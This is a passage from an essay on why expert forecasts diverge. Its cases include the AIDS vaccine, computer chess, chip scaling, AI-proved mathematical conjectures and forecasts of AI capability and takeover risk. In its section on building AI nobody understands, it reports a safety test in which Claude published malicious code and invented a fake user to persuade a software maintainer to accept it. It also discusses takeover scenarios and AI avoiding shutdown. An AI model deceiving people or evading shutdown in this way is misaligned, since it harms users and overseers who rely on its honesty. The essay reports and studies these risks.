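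American officials had said that the public would have a vaccine in early 2021. Their forecast was closer to the truth than the independent experts' best guess, even though officials had an incentive to sound hopeful.

### The AIDS announcement of 1984

On 23 April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the American health secretary, announced that government scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS. McGinnis (1984), an official in Heckler's department, sent colleagues the text of her statement, in which she said she hoped to have a vaccine "ready for testing in about two years". *Background on AIDS Virus* (1984), a paper issued the same day, made the stronger claim that the discovery "will lead to an effective vaccine". AP reported that government scientists at the press conference spoke of testing within two or three years.

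These forecasts agree closely, but they may reflect little more than one person's opinion. Heckler later recalled that she asked Robert Gallo, whose laboratory had isolated the virus, how long a vaccine would take, and that he said two years. She then repeated the figure to the press. A press conference is also much weaker evidence of expert agreement than a survey.

Taken literally, the forecast was nearly right. In 1986, the French researcher Daniel Zagury injected himself and nine children in Zaire with an experimental vaccine, without regulatory approval, according to IAVI Report's *40 years of AIDS vaccine research* (2021). The first official American trial began in August 1987, a little over three years after the announcement. But people remember a different forecast. Office of NIH History's *In Their Own Words* describes Heckler as hoping that a vaccine "could be produced within two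 years". Nobody has produced an effective one in the 42 years since the announcement.

Later statements were more cautious about what would be achieved, though not always about when. In 1997 President Clinton made developing a vaccine within a decade a national goal, though he did not forecast it. In 2011 the immunologist Dennis Burton thought the next two to four years would show a lot about whether an HIV vaccine was feasible. In 2021 IAVI Report, published by a non-profit that develops HIV vaccines, predicted that the next decade would answer many questions about feasibility. The milestone had moved from making a vaccine to learning whether one could be made. Researchers knew far more about HIV by then, and much of what they had learned showed how difficult a vaccine would be to make.

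### Why HIV resisted

The parts of HIV's outer protein that attract the most antibodies vary greatly from one strain to the next, so antibodies against one strain rarely work on many others. The parts that the virus cannot easily change are hidden under a coat of sugar molecules or exposed only briefly. aidsmap's *Scientists are developing on-target HIV vaccines to avoid unhelpful immune responses* (2026) compares the parts that attract the most antibodies to decoys.

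HIV infection is also permanent. The virus copies its genes into the DNA of human immune cells. Some of these cells then go dormant, and drugs and antibodies cannot reach the virus inside them. A COVID-19 vaccine can be very useful even if it only makes an infection milder, because the body clears the virus afterwards. An HIV vaccine has very little time to act before the infection becomes permanent.

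Finally, HIV has no common natural recovery for a vaccine to imitate. Most people who catch the coronavirus recover and have antibodies against the spike, so researchers had good reason to think that the immune system could beat the virus with some preparation. NIAID (2024), the American government's infectious disease institute, notes that some people keep HIV under control without drugs. But they are rare and usually remain infected.

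The officials of 1984 knew some of this. *Background on AIDS Virus* explained that the virus turned its genes into DNA and used the machinery of the cells it infected. But scientists at first mistook it for a variant of a known cancer virus, and nobody yet knew how variable it was or how well it evaded antibodies. The officials were optimistic because scientists had found the virus and learned to grow it in bulk. That was enough to make a blood test, which only needs to detect antibodies, but a vaccine has to produce antibodies that work.

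By 2020, researchers had tested at least five HIV vaccines in large trials without finding any protection. If each had the same 60% chance of success that Kane and colleagues' experts gave the first large COVID-19 trial, and their failures were independent, the chance of all five failing would be only about 1% (0.4⁵). Either their chances were much lower or they all faced the same obstacle, and the biology of HIV suggests both.

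One trial, RV144 in Thailand, did better, finding in 2009 that its vaccine reduced the risk of infection by about 31%. Five years earlier, 22 prominent researchers had publicly questioned the scientific case for the trial. RV144 remains the only HIV vaccine trial to have found significant protection. However, a very similar vaccine failed in South Africa, where researchers stopped the trial in 2020. According to aidsmap, the main change was the adjuvant, an ingredient that strengthens the immune response. The new adjuvant produced a stronger response overall, but not the specific reaction that seems to have helped in Thailand.

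Researchers changed a part of the first vaccine and did not foresee the result, which suggests that they did not understand how that vaccine worked. They also found the explanation afterwards, and the two trials took place in different populations.

After the South African failure, more researchers came to agree that a vaccine must produce broadly neutralising antibodies, which attach to the parts of HIV that hardly vary. They have isolated one that works against 98% of strains in the laboratory, but in 2021, infusions of another, VRC01, protected people no better than a placebo. Pandey's *Experimental HIV Vaccine Shows Breakthrough Promise In Primate Study* reported in July 2026 that an experimental vaccine had led about 44% of macaques to produce broadly neutralising antibodies. Researchers' agreement may well reflect real understanding this time, but only trials in people can confirm it.

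Experts can agree and understand most of the biology but still get the date wrong, as they did with COVID-19. They can also share an early optimism about a disease they do not yet understand, as American officials and scientists did with AIDS. A non-expert could not have told these cases apart by how closely the forecasts agreed, but survival rates were more informative. By July 2020, nearly 12 million people were known to have caught COVID-19 and about 4% of them had died, so the immune systems of millions of survivors had coped with the virus. By January 1984, American authorities had counted 3,000 cases of AIDS, and 43% of those patients had already died.

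## Computing: chess, chips and mathematical conjectures

Unlike the officials who hoped for an AIDS vaccine in 1984, the pioneers of computer chess already had a method that would eventually work, but the date they forecast was still about thirty years too early.

### Chess

In *Heuristic Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell (1958) predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. Simon presented the paper at a banquet for operations researchers in November 1957. Few people were better placed to judge, since the two were developing a chess program that *Allen Newell* (National Academies Press) calls influential. Conversable Economist (2020) calls it striking how much such well-informed people expected to change in ten years.

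A sceptic quoted in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* remembered laughing at the forecast, "because I knew too much about chess". In 1968, when the strongest programs were still well below master level according to AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell*, the Scottish chess master David Levy bet that no computer would win a match against him within ten years. Levy won the bet. IBM's Deep Blue finally beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997. (The title was not at stake, so on a strict reading no computer has ever been champion.)

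The basic method was public before Simon's speech. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described a program that would list every legal move, every reply to it and so on to a fixed depth. It would then score the final positions and work backwards, assuming that each player picks their best move. To score a position, it would add up the values of the pieces, with a queen worth 9 and a rook 5, and adjust for features such as weak pawns.

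With about 30 legal moves in each position, looking 12 moves ahead (six by each player) leads to 30¹², or about 5 × 10¹⁷, final positions. By the early 1960s programmers knew how to skip moves that could not affect the result, which at best cuts the number to about 2 × 30⁶, or 1.5 billion. Deep Blue examined some 200 million positions a second, so it could search these in about seven seconds. A chess program that ran on an IBM computer in 1957 examined about six positions a second and would have needed almost eight years to choose one move.

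Going from six positions a second to 200 million takes 25 doublings. Over 40 years that is one doubling every 19 months, but to do it in ten years, speed would have had to double every five months. The comparison is rough because the 1957 program did more work on each position.

Simon and Newell hoped that a program could consider a few promising moves, as people do, instead of searching so many. But nobody knew how to write rules that picked out the right moves reliably, and in the 1970s programs that looked at every move overtook the selective ones. Good scoring rules also took decades to develop. Deep Blue's scoring rules covered about 8,000 features of a position, and IBM's team adjusted them with help from grandmasters.

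Around 1980 Ken Thompson of Bell Labs made versions of the program Belle play each other and found that searching one move deeper was worth roughly 200 rating points. From then on, people could predict the effect of changing part of the machine and make a reasonable forecast by extrapolating computer speeds. In 1957 the forecasters knew how to search but did not know how deep a champion would have to search. Someone who heard Simon predict a champion within ten years, and heard a chess expert laugh at the idea, could fairly have concluded that something was missing, but not that the method was wrong.

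### The end of chip scaling

Deep Blue was fast partly because chipmakers had kept shrinking transistors, the tiny switches that make up processors. Engineers have been forecasting the end of this shrinking for decades.

| Forecast made | Limit | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 1980, by many engineers | Light cannot print details much smaller than its wavelength | Printing with light will fail at about 1 micrometre | Chipmakers still print with light, at far smaller sizes |
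| 1999, by David Muller and colleagues at Bell Labs | A layer of insulation needs a minimum number of atoms | On current trends, the layer will be close to the limit by 2012 | Intel changed the material in 2007 |
| 2005, by Gordon Moore, co-founder of Intel | Transistors are approaching the size of atoms | A fundamental limit in 10 to 20 years | Chips were still getting denser in 2025 |
| 2016, by the industry's own roadmap | Further shrinking will not pay | Transistors will stop shrinking after 2021 | Shrinking slowed, but density kept rising |

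The limits were mostly real. In a transistor, the voltage on a part called the gate controls the current in a channel beneath it. A thin insulating layer, then made of silicon dioxide, separates the two. Muller and colleagues concluded that this layer could not work below 0.7 nanometres, or about 1.2 nanometres with the manufacturing methods of the time. Intel reached 1.2 nanometres a few years later and stopped there because too much current leaked through.

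However, the gate's control over the channel depends on the ratio

κ / thickness,

where κ measures how strongly the insulating material responds to an electric field. It is about 4 for silicon dioxide and about 20 for hafnium oxide. A hafnium layer can therefore be five times as thick and give the gate the same control, and the leakage falls steeply as the layer gets thicker. The limit on silicon dioxide still holds, but Intel's newer transistors don't depend on it.

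The limit on printing changed in a similar way. The smallest detail that light can print in one exposure is about

0.25 × wavelength / aperture,

where the aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers. With ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 0.93, this is 52 nanometres. Engineers put water between the lens and the chip, which raised the aperture to 1.35 and reduced the smallest detail to 36 nanometres. Then they printed the finest patterns in several passes, and from about 2019 they used light with a wavelength of only 13.5 nanometres.

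These forecasters understood the mechanism, since they could say correctly what would happen to a given design, but they could not predict which designs other people would invent. Their dates, like Newcomb's argument against flight, assumed known materials and methods. When engineers share this assumption, their forecasts can agree closely and all be too early.

The answer also depends on what "the end of scaling" means. The rapid rise in processor clock speeds ended around 2005, when engineers could no longer lower the voltage in step with transistor size. A forecaster who had predicted that slowdown for 2005 would have been right, even though transistors kept shrinking for many years.

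### The exponent of matrix multiplication

A limit on silicon dioxide applies to one design, but a mathematical proof can set a limit on every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. For fifty years, researchers tried to find such a limit for multiplying matrices (tables of numbers).

Multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers) with n rows and n columns in the obvious way takes about n³ multiplications, so doubling n multiplies the work by eight. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. As Quanta Magazine (2024) explains, a fast method for small matrices gives a fast method for large ones, because one can divide a large matrix into blocks. With Strassen's method, doubling n multiplies the work by only seven, so the work grows as n to the power 2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power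 that any method can reach or come arbitrarily close to. It cannot be less than 2, because the answer alone contains n² numbers.

Many researchers expected the exponent of matrix multiplication to be exactly 2, though they had little evidence for this. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) reported that opinions came down to "a sense of how the world should be". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson often heard colleagues express extreme confidence in 2. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he recalls being sceptical, but only because there was no strong argument either way.

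The exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4 (2.25). The AI company OpenAI published the proof on 24 November 2026, and *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes how it works. If some method beat 9/4, one could use it to repeatedly compress networks that test whether all the words in a list are different. Eventually the networks would be smaller than a separate proof allows, so no such method can exist. To multiply two tables that each have 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, any method needs at least 2.8 million multiplications or divisions, although the answer has only a million entries.

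No later event can change the exponent, so a common shock cannot explain why the researchers who expected 2 were all wrong. The small spread of their opinions did not indicate the error.

Their main evidence was probably that the best known exponent kept falling, from 2.81 in 1969 to about 2.37 in 2024. But it would have fallen in much the same way if the true value were 2.25, so the likelihood ratio between 2 and 2.25 was close to 1. In early October 2026 OpenAI published a method that reached 2.25. Other researchers soon found their own proofs, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explained OpenAI's method and gave an explicit algorithm. The record had moved a third of the way from 2.37 to 2, which must have encouraged anyone who believed in 2, but seven weeks later it turned out that no further progress was possible.

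There had been one hint: according to Maier, three researchers showed that this kind of argument could not get below 9/4. But such a result applies only to one approach, and earlier approaches had also run into limits that later ones overcame. Researchers understood their existing methods very well, but not what every possible method must have in common, which is what the exponent depends on.

The month before, in October, AI systems had refuted three other widely believed conjectures that certain problems have no substantially faster solution. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog that Bill Gasarch writes with Lance Fortnow, includes notes on the conjectures that Gasarch had written two years earlier. The reasons he listed for believing them were personal opinion and the fact that many people had looked for a faster method without success.

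Two of the three conjectures failed very narrowly. One concerned finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers. A well-known method takes about n² steps, and Anthropic's new method takes about n to the power 1.9992, which would save about 1% of the steps for a list of a million numbers, if everything else were equal. The third failure, that of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, mattered more. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of simple conditions, and held that the time needed grows exponentially with the number of values. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that OpenAI found a method whose time grows more slowly.

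Experts' shared expectations were sometimes right. Most mathematicians had expected somebody to prove the Riemann hypothesis eventually, and AI systems did so in November.

### When will someone settle P versus NP?

The P versus NP problem asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Suppose someone wants to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group is easy, but no known method finds one much faster than trying every possible group. Tens of thousands of other problems are equivalent to this one, so a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all. Most researchers believe that no fast method exists (P ≠ NP).

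Aaronson and Fortnow both believe that P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes lowering a 97% confidence to 95% after the Exponential Time Hypothesis failed, then raising it to 96% in late November. The first change lowered the odds from about 32:1 to 19:1, so Aaronson treated the failure as about 1.7 times as likely if P = NP as if P ≠ NP.

Aaronson and Fortnow disagree sharply about when a proof of P ≠ NP will come. On 25 November Aaronson said he felt, for the first time, that a proof was "not far". Eight days later Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that he did not expect to see one "in my lifetime by man or machine".

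 The difference is partly one of wording, since "not far" is vague and neither of them gave a probability for any particular year.

Most of the difference seems to come from how they read another result. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, a version of the problem restricted to calculations that use only addition and multiplication. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) compares two formulas, the determinant and the permanent. Both add up the same products, except that the determinant gives half of them a minus sign. The determinant is easy to calculate, but the new proofs show that the work needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of n.

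Researchers had considered VP ≠ VNP a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. Aaronson had never expected a proof that the matrix exponent is above 2 to be much easier than a proof of P ≠ NP. Both proofs arrived within two days. Fortnow called VP ≠ VNP the most important result of the year in the field, but he still sees no good approach to P ≠ NP. A proof of P ≠ NP would have to rule out every efficient algorithm, including every possible neural network, and Fortnow thinks "we have no real way to understand computation".

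Fortnow also argued, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), that P versus NP requires new techniques that AI will not find on its own. There is some evidence against this. *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (Gasarch, 2026) describes a proof by OpenAI's system about how many colours are needed to colour every point of a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. People had shown that at least five are needed by searching for ever more complicated arrangements of points. OpenAI's system took a different approach, using an old idea in a new way, and proved that at least six are needed. However, Fortnow noted in *Open No More* (2026) that AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems OpenAI gave it for its October release.

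A reader of Fortnow's blog objected that AI may soon do centuries' worth of mathematical research in months, so being sure that AI will fail would be like being sure that people would fail for centuries. Fortnow's own record somewhat supports this objection. In 2022, having AI fill in the details of a proof seemed a distant dream, and within five years AI was finding the proofs.

Gasarch's forecasts for another problem, the Unique Games Conjecture, show how much such a change can matter. In 2006 Gasarch expected a proof by 2011, and in 2016 by 2026. In January 2026 Gasarch expected it to take another 10 to 20 years, but the proof came that autumn. Gasarch (2026), *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, puts the gap at seven months. Gasarch had thought about the conjecture for twenty years but did not foresee who or what would prove it.

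P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. An outsider who took the disagreement as a sign that nobody understands the problem would probably be right, but wouldn't need to infer this from the forecast dates, because Fortnow says so directly. Aaronson wrote "Who the hell knows?" after wondering whether the proof would come tomorrow or in a year.

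## Forecasts of advanced AI

The AI systems that settled these conjectures in 2026 also changed many people's forecasts of AI, but the forecasts still differ widely. They cover at least three subjects: what AI will be able to do, how it will affect the economy, and whether it will cause a catastrophe. Someone can expect very capable AI soon and still doubt that it will quickly transform the economy or kill anyone.

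### Capability, the economy and catastrophe

Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody slows AI down, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks full automation is as likely to come after 2040 as before (reported in Patel, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026).

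Those forecasts are about capability. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators find faster ways to test drugs. Narayanan and Kapoor had already described AI as a "normal technology", like electricity, in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025).

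The record so far partly supports them. Todd found that most forecasters underestimated AI's capabilities but correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. They also underestimated AI companies' revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

Paul Christiano, who developed a method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, recently joined OpenAI's board. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He put the risk for the coming year alone at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), Christiano uses "takeover" to mean a situation in which AI systems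 with goals run the world, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as one person against the American military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but he is not forecasting extinction.

Some of Christiano's estimates are conditional. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports a one-in-three chance that, without any slowdown, an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. If the 10% for next year also assumes no slowdown, then

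10% / 33% ≈ 30%,

so Christiano expects a takeover within the year in about three in ten of the cases where such an AI exists. Someone who accepted the 30% but saw only a 3% chance of such an AI would put the risk at about 1%. Their forecasts of catastrophe would differ by a factor of ten, although they agreed about how dangerous the AI would be.

### The dispute over a feedback loop

In November Erdil discussed these forecasts with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. Erdil said they disagreed mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which AIs improve the methods for training AI, the better AIs find further improvements, and the cycle continues without any more computing power or real-world data. This might produce ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gives this scenario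 a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%.

A difference of this size can separate two median dates by more than a decade. Suppose two forecasters agree that full automation will arrive before 2030 if the feedback loop takes hold, and that otherwise it is equally likely to arrive at any time between 2030 and 2060. If one gives the loop a 55% chance, that forecaster's median falls before 2030. If the other gives it 20%, the remaining 30 points have to come from the slower 80%, and the median is

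2030 + (0.30 / 0.80) × 30 ≈ 2041.

The two medians alone make Erdil's and Kokotajlo's views look further apart than they are. The two agreed that the difference in their probabilities was not huge, and Patel, who had expected a debate, was surprised by how much they agreed on.

Forecasters disagree about a mechanism, namely whether each improvement in AI makes the next one come faster. Suppose AIs take six months to double the efficiency of AI training. If each further doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the one before, ten doublings take about 27 months. If each takes 1.2 times as long, because the easy improvements come first, ten doublings take about 13 years. As with the nuclear chain reaction, the result depends on whether one number is above or below 1. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes a similar problem with forecasts based on the length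 of the coding tasks that AI can complete. People disagree strongly about how much this trend will speed up as AI improves, which can lead to vastly different predictions.

Patel and Kapoor's group disagree about another part of the loop. Both accept that AI does best on tasks whose results are easy to check. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between these tasks and open-ended ones, and report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote for the group. Patel thinks most AI research is easy to check, because a company can test whether a new algorithm makes training more efficient. More experiments in which AI agents do research could settle much of this disagreement.

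### Have forecasts converged?

Some capability forecasts moved closer together in 2026. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In 2025, Erdil appeared with Tamay Besiroglu on a podcast episode titled *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. Erdil's median estimate is now 14 years, although the episode title may refer to a different milestone.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts hardly changed in August, but by 10 November all its forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The main reason was a report by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone had multiplied the pace by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this was below 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model.

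So they came to agree just after learning that their model had been badly wrong. They may well be right to trust METR's measurement over the model, but METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. The forecasts are also not independent of one another. They draw on the same public METR report, so any mistake in it affects all of them at once. Patel's essay relies on that report too, and Patel researched and wrote parts of the essay with Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*.

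It is harder to tell whether the whole field has converged. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers typically expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026. Many of those researchers must have changed their forecasts since, but perhaps not by the same amount.

Forecasters have less reason to converge on the likelihood of catastrophe, because faster progress in mathematics doesn't show what a superhuman AI would want. Erdil and Kokotajlo also discussed how well such AIs would treat people, and how much it matters that current AIs mostly seem nice.

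### What AI researchers know about the risk arguments

If sceptics simply haven't heard the case for concern, risk estimates should converge as more sceptics hear it. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had published at a leading AI conference. About 10% (111 people) replied, two-thirds of them academics.

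Of these, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (77% in the body of the paper). But 43% agreed that people generally overstate these risks, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The 78% figure therefore shows that most respondents think the subject deserves attention, but it is weak evidence of how large they think the risk is.

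Field also asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. 21% of respondents said they knew the term well or fairly well, and another 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. Field writes that only 21% had heard of it, but the true share was probably well above that.

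People who knew the term better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Ten respondents were AI safety researchers, who were much more concerned than everyone else and presumably knew the vocabulary, so they alone could have produced much of this correlation. It is also unclear whether knowing the term leads to concern or the reverse, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

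Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with its premises. However, people can accept an idea without knowing the term for it. About half of respondents (51%) agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, though most of them didn't know the term. Respondents also each read one of four short passages, three of which warned about advanced technology. None of the passages changed opinions by a statistically significant amount, but this was a weak test, since the reading took five minutes and only 87 people got that far. People who volunteer for a survey on AI safety may also be unusually interested in the subject or unusually annoyed by it.

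### Eight weeks of debate

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much stronger test in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, choosing them because they disagreed strongly. All the concerned participants were experts in the field, recommended by staff at the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the typical concerned participant spent 31. The table gives median answers from the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

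| Question | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before the debate | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, after the debate | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

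Each group changed its forecast by about a fifth of its starting figure, which was five percentage points for the concerned group and 0.02 percentage points for the sceptics. Many participants did not attribute these changes to the arguments they had heard. After the debate, the concerned group still gave odds of catastrophe about 200 times those given by the sceptics.

This is evidence that missing information was not the main cause of the disagreement. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so both had apparently understood them. If the groups had differed only in what they knew, eight weeks of sharing information should have brought them much closer together.

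The sceptics and the concerned group seem to have had different models of the world. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, so the rapid extinction of humanity is unlikely. The concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations. One of the best questions the participants found for narrowing the gap between the groups was whether METR or a similar group would report by 2030 that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that the answer to one of the top questions would close only about 5% of the gap, on average.

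Both groups were almost certain that AI would outperform people at most kinds of thinking by 2100, so the gap was not mainly about capability either. The researchers traced it to four things: how soon AI would far surpass humans at everything, how often AIs would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would remain to kill every human, and how well society would respond. Only the second is directly about how a trained AI works, so an expert could understand neural networks perfectly and still be badly wrong about how governments would respond.

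The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it cannot show how far a typical pair of experts would converge. In the journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (*Risk Analysis*, 2025), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues present it as exploring the limits of this kind of debate.

The experiment is also more than three years old. According to Todd, superforecasters have since underestimated AI progress more than AI experts have. That should reduce our confidence in the sceptics' slower timetable, but it doesn't show that they were wrong about the danger, because they already expected very capable AI this century. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how far to trust a group's forecasts for 2100 if its forecasts for 2030 turn out to be right.

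### Building what nobody understands

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that expert disagreement about AI is not reassuring, because companies can build AI without understanding it. Developers design a training procedure that adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the system scores well, but they do not design the mechanism those numbers form. If a more powerful system requires only more training or a better procedure, experts could still disagree about how it works when it surpasses them. Their disagreement would then be no evidence of how soon that will happen.

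Recent progress supports this argument. Patel points out that advances in neural networks over the past 15 years have not needed much new theory. A network solved a Millennium Prize problem without anyone first having to explain how networks do mathematics, and it did so 28 years ahead of the researchers' typical forecast.

AI may be less exceptional than this suggests. Engineers ran steam engines for over a century before physicists worked out the theory of heat, and the Wrights chose their wings by measuring dozens of shapes instead of deriving the best one. These examples support the conclusion more than they weaken it, since they mean that disagreement was never a reliable sign of how far off those technologies were either.

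Developers understand part of the process. They can often forecast how an AI's scores will improve as they add computing power, much as chess programmers could forecast improvement once Thompson had measured the value of searching one move deeper. Todd attributes some of the forecasting errors to misreading such trends. On a logarithmic scale, rising from 2% to 4% on a test is as big a step as rising from 10% to 20%, so when the trend is steady, a low score can become a high one surprisingly soon.

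Developers know much less about how training gives a system its goals. Geoffrey Hinton warned that an AI which produces answers people like may not be pursuing the goals they intended. At the same event, Christiano gave the example of a safety test in which Anthropic's AI, Claude, published malicious code and then created a fake user to persuade the person responsible for the software to accept it. Forecasts of takeover therefore depend on a mechanism that nobody can yet explain, whereas forecasts of capability can rest on fairly regular trends.

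The argument removes a reason for reassurance, because it shows that powerful AI could arrive while experts still disagree. It doesn't show that powerful AI will arrive soon. People who lack a theory can't foresee obstacles either, as was the case for the American officials who hoped for an AIDS vaccine. If experts would disagree about as much when superhuman AI was three years away as when it was thirty years away, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and their disagreement is little evidence for either timeline.

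The case for caution rests on ignorance of the mechanism, and it would hold even if every expert gave the same probability of disaster. An engineer who cannot predict what a change to a system will do cannot promise that the system is safe.

### Can these probabilities guide policy?

Suppose a government considers a law that would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe by a tenth. The law would lower the risk by two percentage points according to the concerned group's final estimate, and by 0.012 percentage points according to the sceptics'. These benefits differ by a factor of about 170, so a cost-benefit calculation depends heavily on which group's estimate the government uses. Surveys by AI Impacts showed that the wording of the question can also change the estimates.

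In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability is the wrong tool when most of the uncertainty comes from ignorance. Lohn imagines a die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank, and three sides that nobody has seen. The visible sides suggest a one-in-three chance of rolling a star. But the die could have as few as one star or as many as four, so the chance could be as low as one in six or as high as four in six.

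Lohn divides an expert's view in the same way, into evidence for a catastrophe (C), evidence against it (N) and ignorance. The three add up to 1, and the probability of a catastrophe is C / (C + N). Lohn calls whatever the evidence has not ruled out (1 − N) the "plausibility". The table shows how the two groups could have reached their original estimates from the same evidence for a catastrophe.

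| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 50% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% | 99.9% |

In this case the 250-fold gap would come entirely from how much each group thinks it knows about why a catastrophe won't happen. Lohn doubts the participants meant this, since the concerned group's argument about intelligent species is evidence for a catastrophe. But nobody asked them, and Lohn recommends that policymakers also ask experts how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

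Lohn admits that these answers, like the probabilities, are attempts to "quantify the unknowable", and different ways of combining several experts' answers can give quite different results. Replacing the probabilities would not necessarily calm anyone either, because an expert who admits to great ignorance has to treat a catastrophe as highly plausible.

Some decisions may not need a precise figure. Kapoor and colleagues want governments to prepare society to withstand many kinds of harm from AI, and this preparation would be useful under a wide range of estimates. Many of the sceptics in the debate considered their own forecasts of catastrophe worryingly high, although the typical figure was about one in 800.

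## How to find out what a spread is made of

Forecasts of AI, like those of most new technologies, mix a dispute about a mechanism with disputes about definitions, politics and the wording of surveys. Separating these requires asking the experts more than one question. The table lists seven tests.

| Test | What it removes or allows for | Sign of a real dispute about the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
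| Name one exact milestone | People dating different events | The forecasts stay far apart |
| State the conditions, such as the budget | Different guesses about money and politics | They stay apart on the same budget |
| Compare public forecasts with private or scored ones | Exaggeration, herding and salesmanship | Private forecasts differ just as much |
| Allow for the horizon | The spread that most distant forecasts have | The spread is wide even for its distance |
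| Ask for density forecasts | Different guesses by people who all admit they don't know | Confident ranges do not overlap |
| Ask what would happen if someone changed one part | Disputes about luck, demand or timing | People predict different results |
| Ask which evidence would change each person's mind | Gaps in what people have read | People name the same experiment and expect different results |

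### Milestones, budgets and distance

Gordon and Helmer tried some of these tests at RAND, an American research organisation, in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and answer again. Six panels went through four rounds, about two months apart. Of the 82 participants, 42 were RAND staff or consultants.

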